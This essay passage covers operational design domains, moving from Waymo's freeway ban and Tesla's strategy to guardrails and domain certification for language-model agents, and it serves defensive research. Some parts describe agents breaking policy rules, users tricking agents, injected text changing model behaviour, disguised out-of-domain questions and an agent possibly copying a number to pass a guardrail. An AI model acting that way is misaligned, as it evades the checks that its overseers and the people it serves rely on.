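For passengers, a freeway ban mainly means slower or unavailable trips. ABC7 News' *Waymo pauses freeway rides to improve response in construction zones* (2026) reported that San Francisco riders could not take Waymo to the airport when the company paused freeway driving in May. Other trips remain possible on surface streets. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that the pause can affect how a ride's length and price compare with those of Uber or Lyft.

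Driverless cars also rely on people for some decisions. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm how to proceed at intersections where the traffic lights had failed. So many requests arrived at once that the staff could not keep up, and the waiting cars contributed to gridlock.

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars needs one confirmation per car per hour, and each takes a person 30 seconds. On average, about eight people are busy. If a power cut raises the rate to 20 confirmations per car per hour, the fleet needs about 167 people. A company that hires only enough staff for ordinary days will have too few when an event affects a whole city, but if it hires for the worst day, it will usually be paying most of them to wait.

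For the freeway recall in June, Waymo changed the software and also made more remote assistance available for cars that enter a construction zone.

### Building for nearly all roads from the start

Tesla, by contrast, has long aimed to build one system that can drive on nearly any road, and it learns from the cars of customers who supervise the system themselves.

Cars that drive everywhere encounter more kinds of roads and more unusual events than a fleet confined to a few cities, which gives engineers more varied training data. The engineers also have only one system to maintain. If that system does not depend on detailed local maps, repainted lanes cannot make its map out of date, and the company doesn't need to prepare each city separately. A system that has learned to handle roadworks in thousands of towns might also cope better with unfamiliar roadworks.

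Waymo's difficulties give this argument some support. Roadworks and floods occur in nearly every city, and testing each new area did not prevent the failures of 2026. Mercedes chose a supervised system for city streets, which also suggests that carmakers see a market for a wide domain, even if the driver has to keep watching.

A safety claim about nearly all roads is much harder to state and check than one about a restricted domain. Someone has to decide what "nearly all" excludes and what level of performance to promise in each condition. A good average can hide a poor result on unlit rural roads in fog. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once per million miles, a company needs about three million miles without one, assuming the failures are independent and the software does not change. If the claim concerns a condition that makes up 1% of driving, the company needs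 about 300 million miles in total to collect three million in that condition.

A large fleet can collect those miles faster, but miles with a supervising driver are weaker evidence about driverless cars, because the driver prevents some crashes. Tesla's robotaxi service still used human drivers when Waymo opened its freeway service, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Tesla has since launched the Cybercab in Austin, Texas. NHTSA opened an investigation one day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). This is weak evidence against Tesla's strategy, because an investigation is not a finding that the car is unsafe. The launch shows that a company with a general system may still introduce it in one city first.

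Waymo can cite its large driverless service as evidence for gradual expansion. In May 2026 it reported providing 500,000 trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Its published comparison with human drivers shows fewer injury crashes, but the human benchmarks cover only surface streets, so the result cannot support a claim about freeways. Comparing Waymo's record with Tesla's would also be misleading unless both companies' miles came from similar roads and their cars had the same level of human supervision.

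Dividing a domain into recognisable parts also makes it easier for a regulator to stop only the part of a service where something goes wrong. The DMV, for example, could ban Waymo from freeways and let it continue on city streets. If a company claims only that its system works almost everywhere, the regulator has less information about which part to stop.

### What engineers must examine again when a domain grows

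*ODD Change Management*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes three ways a company may change a domain. It may start with a small ODD and enlarge it, as Waymo did when it added freeways. It may move an approved system to another region, for example from Japan to Europe. Or it may move a system into a field with different rules, as when a transport vehicle built for warehouses starts using public roads.

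In each case the company already has safety work it wants to keep. Fraunhofer IESE's method records which features of the surroundings each part of that work depends on. The parts include the hazard analysis, the search for conditions that can cause danger even when nothing has broken, and the test scenarios. When engineers add a feature to the domain, software uses these records to list the safety requirements they need to re-examine.

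The method also groups similar things under one abstract concept. A warehouse worker and a pedestrian both belong to "Humans at Risk", so engineers can find the requirements that protected the worker and check whether they are adequate for the pedestrian. Fraunhofer IESE offers this work as a service to companies and has tested it in industry projects, but its account does not report how much effort the method saves.

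Applied to a robotaxi that moves from city streets to freeways, this kind of analysis might give the following results:

| Existing safety work | Does it carry over to freeways? |
|---|---|
| Rule against entering a closed lane | Yes |
| Analysis of danger to road workers | Partly, because a collision would be faster |
| Distance at which the car must recognise cones | No, because stopping takes about 106 m from 65 mph and 16 m from 25 mph |
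| Tests of which hazard takes priority | No, because freeways have different combinations of hazards |
| Crash comparison with human drivers on streets | No |

The fourth row is easy to overlook. A car may recognise cones and avoid fast traffic in separate tests, yet drive into a closed lane when both are present. Each new condition also combines with the existing ones. If engineers test each road type in four kinds of weather, by day and by night, and with five kinds of disruption, one more road type adds 40 combinations.

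Like any list of conditions, the model of the surroundings can be incomplete. If it omits police officers who slow traffic, for example, the analysis will not identify them as something to test.

### Is a larger domain worth it?

A company should widen a domain if the value of the added conditions exceeds the cost of the new evidence plus the harm that may still occur. For a new type of road, this can be written as

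B > E/n + m × r × h

where B is the yearly value of the added trips, E is the cost of the evidence, n is the number of years over which the company spreads that cost, m is the number of miles driven each year, r is the number of serious failures per mile, and h is the average cost of a failure. Since nobody knows r exactly, a cautious company uses the highest value that its tests have not ruled out.

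Suppose freeway trips would be worth $10 million a year and involve 20 million miles of driving. The company tests its cars on freeways for one million miles, at $3 a mile, and has no serious failures. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is then at most about three per million miles, or 60 failures a year. If a failure costs $100,000 on average, the harm could be as much as about $6 million a year. The testing costs $3 million, or $0.6 million a year when spread over five years. The total of $6.6 million a year is less than the $10 million benefit, so the expansion is worthwhile.

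If a failure costs $500,000 on average, the possible harm rises to $30 million and the company should wait. Ten million miles of testing without a failure would cost $6 million a year but reduce the possible harm to $3 million. The total of $9 million is just below the value of the trips, so the extra testing would make the expansion worthwhile. But if the company changes the software substantially, it may not be able to count all the earlier miles.

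The formula leaves out who benefits and who is harmed. Passengers and the company gain from a faster route, while road workers face much of the danger from a car that enters a closed lane. This is one reason to let a regulator decide. Refusing an expansion can also cause harm, because many people who cannot take a robotaxi will still make the trip in a car with a human driver. To weigh this harm, the regulator would need to compare the safety of robotaxis and human drivers on the same type of road.

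The California ban makes that evidence harder to collect. The DMV will lift it only when Waymo shows that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but the ban prevents driverless testing on the state's freeways. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

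## Can a general-purpose AI model be given an operating domain?

Unlike a driving system, whose makers can list the roads and weather it has to handle, a general-purpose AI model has no list of operating conditions, because its makers do not decide what people will use it for. A language model, which is a neural network trained to predict and produce text, may translate letters for one company and draft contracts for another. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argued that assessing the risks of such a model as a whole is intractable, because it has too many applications and each brings its own hazards. Khlaaf proposed giving each application an operational design domain and a separate risk assessment. The security firm Trail of Bits published the proposal in March 2023, and it has circulated as a preprint since June 2026.

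Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Even when two applications share a risk, its source and consequences can differ. A model that misreads a date might cause an airline passenger to miss a flight or a hospital patient to miss a cancer scan.

### Five categories for a hospital assistant

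Suppose a hospital builds an appointment assistant on a general language model. Patients write to it in ordinary language, and it can look up free slots and book, move or cancel appointments. Khlaaf describes an AI system's domain under five headings, which might be filled in like this:

| Category | The appointment assistant | A hazard to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Health care, outpatient appointments | A patient with an urgent symptom gets a slot in six weeks |
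| Users and agents | Patients, relatives, booking clerks | A relative cancels an appointment the patient wanted |
| Vector (where harm can enter or spread) | Chat window, booking software, training data | Text pasted into a message changes what the model does |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language and others | The assistant misreads dates from patients who write little English |
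| Assets | Medical records, clinic time, staff | The assistant reveals another patient's appointment |

Assessors work through combinations of these categories and rate each hazard by its severity and likelihood. A missed urgent symptom could be rated "catastrophic", the highest of four severity levels, because the patient might die. Khlaaf does not offer a way to estimate the likelihood of such a miss. She notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers cannot work out its failure rate from the design.

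She also distinguishes being safe from doing what the designers intended. An assistant that fills every cancelled slot within a minute would serve its purpose, but it might give all those slots to patients who are constantly online. The protected characteristics category should prompt an assessor to notice this.

However, these categories, such as "disability", help an assessor identify whom the assistant might harm, whereas conditions in a driving ODD, such as "daylight", restrict when a car may operate. The hospital cannot switch the assistant off for disabled patients. Khlaaf's method is therefore a way of finding hazards, and her worked entries illustrate it but do not test it on a deployed system. To enforce a domain, the hospital needs conditions that a program can check.

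### Requests, tools and training

The hospital can try to restrict what patients ask the model, what the model can do through its tools, and what it has learned.

A program can check the form of a request exactly. For example, it can require a logged-in patient, a clinic from the hospital's list and a date in the next 90 days. It cannot check the meaning of a free-text message as exactly, because nobody has a precise rule for deciding which sentences are about appointments.

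Tools are the easiest part to restrict. The model can change the appointment book only by producing a structured command, such as "cancel appointment 4417", for ordinary software to carry out. That software can check the command against the hospital's rules and reject it if it breaks them, whatever conversation led up to it. If the assistant has no tool for prescribing drugs, it cannot prescribe any, although it can still write bad advice about them.

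Engineers can establish which documents went into a model's training, but not everything the model learned from them. Further training can discourage a model from discussing a subject without removing the knowledge. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers can still extract information that such training has suppressed. Network verifiers don't solve this problem, since proofs over a whole domain have so far covered only small networks with a few numerical inputs.

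### Rules on an agent's tools

An agent is a language model that can call tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies how far ordinary program code can keep agents within their rules. It calls such code a symbolic guardrail. The common alternative, a neural guardrail, uses another AI model to judge the agent's behaviour, and that model can also make mistakes.

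They first reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of tests) for the security and safety of agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Only seven stated rules precise enough to check. Two of those gave rules for single tasks, and the other five concerned agents with one kind of job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents stated checkable rules for the agent as a whole. This fits Khlaaf's argument that a general model needs a defined use before anyone can assess it, though benchmarks reflect what researchers chose to test and may not match what companies require.

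Hong and colleagues then examined the rules for three agents. Code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for an airline's customer service agent, 17 of 18 for a car's voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, for a total of 93 of 126 (74%). The medical benchmark had no safety policy, so the researchers used language models to generate one, and no medical expert reviewed it. Excluding the medical policy, the share is 86%.

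Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable requirements. The hospital could use the same kinds:

- Before cancelling an appointment, the software compares its patient number with that of the logged-in patient.
- The patient has to press a button to confirm, so the model's own report that the patient agreed does not count.
- After a booking, the patient sees a fixed message with the date and place taken from the appointment book.

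The remaining five needed more elaborate code that tracks the order of tool calls or the flow of information between them.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented facts, the order of questions, and common sense. One airline rule forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program cannot reliably detect whether the customer has asked. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can enforce this rule perfectly, but the rule would refuse a customer who wrote "please pay for my hotel".

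### Effects on safety and usefulness

Hong and colleagues measured the effect of the guardrails by running the agents with and without them. In both conditions, the model had the full written policy in its instructions.

| Agent | Model | Tasks | Broke an enforceable rule, no guardrails | Success without guardrails | Success with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-4o | 50 | 52% | 36% | 48% |
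| Airline | GPT-5 | 50 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car | GPT-5 | 100 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 300 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With guardrails, agents broke no enforceable rules in any task. This was guaranteed because the same code that defined a violation also blocked it. The useful measurements are how often agents broke the rules without guardrails and whether the guardrails interfered with their work.

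The guardrails did not appear to lower the agents' success rate. The rate rose in every row, although only the increases for the car and medical agents were statistically significant. When a guardrail blocked a call, it returned a message explaining which rule the call had broken, so the agent could try something else. Without the guardrail, the agent could finish the task wrongly and stop.

The medical test also shows that narrow tools reduce rule-breaking. The agent originally had two general tools for reading and writing any record, and it broke a rule in 39% of tasks. With eight tools for specific jobs, it broke a rule in 23% of tasks, before the researchers added any guardrails. Its success rate also fell, from 64% to 59%, but then rose to 67% with the guardrails. When simulated users tried to trick the agent, it broke a rule in 78% of tasks with the general tools and 62% with the specific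 ones.

The guarantee depends on the guardrail code, which the researchers tested but did not formally verify. The rules themselves may also be too weak. The airline's cancellation guardrail, for example, compares the ticket's owner with a customer number that the agent supplies. If the agent could look up the owner and copy that number, any ticket would pass the check. The hospital should therefore take the patient number from the login rather than from the model.

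### Domains declared as conditions on inputs

In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) proposes a stricter definition of an operating domain for software that checks AI answers. The domain must be a condition on the form of the input, declared in advance, that a program can test before doing the work. "Polynomial equations of degree 4 or less with real coefficients" qualifies, but "whatever the solver happens to solve" does not, because it makes any claim of success true by definition.

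Yin wants such domains because common ways of checking answers can miss omissions. In one of Yin's tests, a system had to find every value of *a* that met a condition. It answered 2, which substitution confirmed, but 0 also worked. Substitution tests only the proposed answers, so it can't reveal a missing one. If the problem belongs to a class that a solver can solve completely, a program can compare {2} with the full set {0, 2} and detect the omission.

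Yin's medical example uses the Alvarado score, which estimates the risk of appendicitis from eight findings, such as the patient's temperature. A record is inside the domain if all eight fields contain valid values, which a program can check. If some are missing, Yin's program returns the range of possible scores. One fictional patient's range was 3 to 8, too wide to support a diagnosis, while another's was 7 to 9, which indicated high risk even without the missing value. The program guarantees that the arithmetic is correct, but not that a patient with a high score has appendicitis. Yin argues that no verifier can give a complete guarantee for open-ended questions of diagnosis or fact.

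The difference between checking proposed answers and finding all answers is a matter of logic, but it doesn't show that Yin's scheme improves AI systems. The evidence for that is poor so far. On 20 mathematics problems, a language model working alone solved all 20 in each of three runs, while the system with Yin's verifiers solved 16, 15 and 13. Independent human raters have not tested whether people would apply the scheme consistently.

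Yin's test for an honest domain is also too strict, because it requires the guarantee to fail for cases just outside the boundary. The equation x⁵ = 32 is outside the domain of degree 4 or less, yet a solver easily finds its only real solution, 2. This shows only that the domain is conservative, which is not a flaw.

If the hospital accepted only requests with a patient number, a clinic and a date in fixed fields, it could use an ordinary form instead of a language model. The model is useful because it can turn "the Thursday after next, but not before the school run" into a date and time. The exact check therefore belongs on the command the model produces, which is where Hong and colleagues put theirs.

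### Layered contracts

A different proposal divides the checks by when the necessary information becomes available. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe three layers around an agent, linked by contracts so that each layer's guarantee is the next one's assumption:

1. The user layer checks the agent's plan against the user's request, permissions and policy before the agent observes its surroundings.
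2. The operational layer checks whether the present situation is inside the operating domain, and blocks any part of the plan that is not.
3. The functional layer monitors and corrects the agent's actions while it carries them out.

In one example, a caregiver in a care home sends a robot to three residents' rooms. The user layer rejects a route that would take the robot through a bathroom with its camera on. The operational layer removes one visit because a clinical procedure has closed that room. The functional layer stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor.

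Each contract holds only with some probability. If the layers succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the chance that all three succeed is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 1 − 1

because in the worst case their failures never coincide and simply add up. With the illustrative values 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the failures add up to 0.23, so the agent is safe in at least 77% of tasks. If engineers know how often each later layer succeeds on the plans that earlier layers have passed, they can multiply the rates instead. Using 0.94 and 0.96 for the later layers gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. A hospital with 1,000 requests a day could not accept 140 unsafe ones, so the layers would have to be far more reliable than in this example.

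These two formulas are standard results in probability. Another of the paper's bounds appears to be wrong. It adds back the cases in which two layers fail together but does not correct for cases in which all three fail, so its "minimum" of 0.830 is higher than the paper's exact result of 0.826. That result also differs from the 86%, which the paper presents as exact too, so the illustrative inputs cannot all describe one robot.

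The claim that an agent needs at least three layers rests on stated premises. A check made before the robot sets out cannot use sensor readings that do not exist yet, and a check made once they exist may come after an unauthorised plan has begun. If permission, surroundings and movement must each be certified at their own stage, then three stages are needed. The premise about movement suits a robot better than an appointment assistant, which might need only checks of the plan and of each command.

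Nobody has yet shown how to obtain the probabilities for a real agent. The usual statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans. If several layers use the same language model, one weakness in it may cause them all to fail. The developer would also have to repeat all the measurements after replacing the model. Bensalem and colleagues call their bounds a target for certification and list these problems as unsolved.

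### Objections and replies

A patient might write to an appointment assistant, "My chest has felt tight since Tuesday, can I move my check-up to next week?" The request to move an appointment appears to be inside the assistant's domain, but the message also describes a possible emergency, which the assistant should not handle alone. Ordinary language has no sharp boundary between requests inside and outside the domain, and even people who write rules professionally have trouble drawing one. In one business benchmark, Hong and colleagues found two almost identical questions about whether a sales lead qualified, where the correct response was to refuse one on privacy grounds and answer the other.

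The usual reply is to put the boundary at the tools, where it can be sharp, and to send doubtful messages to a person. The hospital could show a nurse every message that mentions the chest, breathing or bleeding. This would catch the patient above, along with many people asking about the chest clinic, but would miss someone who wrote "I feel like an elephant is sitting on me". The hospital can improve its list of terms as it learns. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* that many workplace rules exist only in staff's judgement, and someone has to draw them out before a program can apply them. In one of their cases, auditors who worked with an AI model found inconsistencies in their own criteria and revised them.

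Critics can also object that a guarantee about the wrapper, the code around the model, doesn't cover the quality of the model's answers. Hong and colleagues' results support this objection, since GPT-5 with guardrails broke none of the airline's enforceable rules but still failed 30% of the tasks. An appointment assistant could likewise book the right patient into the wrong clinic without breaking any rule the software checks.

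This is a real limit, but other verified components share it. The proof of the seL4 kernel, for example, did not cover the helicopter's flight software. A guarantee that no patient can cancel another's appointment is useful on its own, and it leaves the hospital with fewer failures to look for in testing. But it would be a mistake to advertise the assistant as "verified" because of that guarantee.

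The most practical objection is that many restricted models are restricted only by their instructions, which they may not follow. Every agent in Hong and colleagues' tests had written rules, but without guardrails the agents broke at least one rule in at least a fifth of the tasks on each benchmark. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading models with no separate domain checker failed to recognise that questions were out of domain in 12% of plain cases and 71% of those that testers had disguised. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

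Better models follow instructions more closely. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the airline agent's violations from 52% to 20% of tasks, and newer models may do better. But the hospital has no reason to accept even a small failure rate for a rule that code can enforce. Instructions are reasonable for tone and other matters that code cannot judge, provided the hospital can tolerate some mistakes.

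### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk AI according to its use, much as Khlaaf recommends. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, as its provider describes it. The Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and essential services, with some exemptions. It also covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, or is itself such a product.

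The list of high-risk uses includes prioritising emergency patients but not booking routine appointments. The high-risk duties would therefore probably not apply to the hospital's assistant while it only books appointments. If the hospital began using the assistant to decide which emergency patients to treat first, the hospital would change its intended purpose and could take on the duties of a provider. These include managing risks, keeping technical documentation and designing the system for human oversight. The provider of a high-risk system must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it cannot limit its analysis to the uses it recommends.

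The Act treats general-purpose models separately, since they have no single purpose to classify. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate them and reduce those risks. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025.

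The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

An intended purpose is only a promise, however, and the Act leaves providers to work out how to keep a system to it.

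### A small model or a restricted large one?

Instead of restricting a general model, the hospital could train a small one only on appointment conversations. The guardrails on the assistant's tools would give the same guarantee with either model, because they check commands. The choice of model matters for everything the guardrails do not cover, such as how well the assistant interprets requests and what it writes to patients.

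A general model is likely to handle unusual phrasing and other languages better than a purpose-built one, because it was trained on far more text. Hong and colleagues found that, under identical guardrails, the stronger of two general models completed 70% of the airline tasks and the weaker completed 48%, but they did not test a purpose-built model.

A small model has less unrelated knowledge that people could misuse. Emde and colleagues take advantage of this in VALID, a system that still uses a larger, general model to propose each reply. A small "guide" model, trained only on text from the intended domain, can reject the reply. In one experiment, on Shakespeare's plays, the guide had 33.7 million parameters and the general model had about two billion.

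For a proposed reply *y* to a message *x*, the system compares L(y|x), the probability that the general model gives to the reply, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives to it. It accepts a reply of N tokens (words or parts of words) only if

L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ × G(y)

where k sets how far the two models may differ. If it rejects the reply, it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer. In a single attempt, the chance of producing a given reply is L(y|x), and the system returns that reply only if this is no greater than the right-hand side. Over T attempts, the chance of returning it is therefore at most T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

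The guide never receives the user's message, so no wording can raise this limit. For an off-topic reply of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.01 under the guide, the limit with k = 2 and T = 1 is 4¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. An attacker might find a message that makes the general model almost certain to propose this reply, but the system would then reject it because the two models' probabilities for it would be too far apart.

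This is a proof, and it applies to models far too large for the network verifiers used on ACAS Xu. But it limits the probability of each reply separately, and an answer about tax fraud can be worded in many ways. If 10¹⁵ off-topic replies each had a limit of 10⁻¹⁴, the limits would add up to 10, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot calculate the total for all forbidden replies, so they estimate the worst single case from a sample. The method also does nothing to keep replies accurate, so a reply can give the wrong day for an appointment and still be on topic.

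The hospital could avoid both problems by never showing patients text the model wrote. The model would turn each patient's message into a command, the guardrails would check it, and the patient would see a fixed reply with details from the appointment book. The assistant could then not say anything off-topic or misstate a date that the book records correctly. It could still choose the wrong appointment to move, and it could not answer a patient who asked whether to stop eating before the scan.
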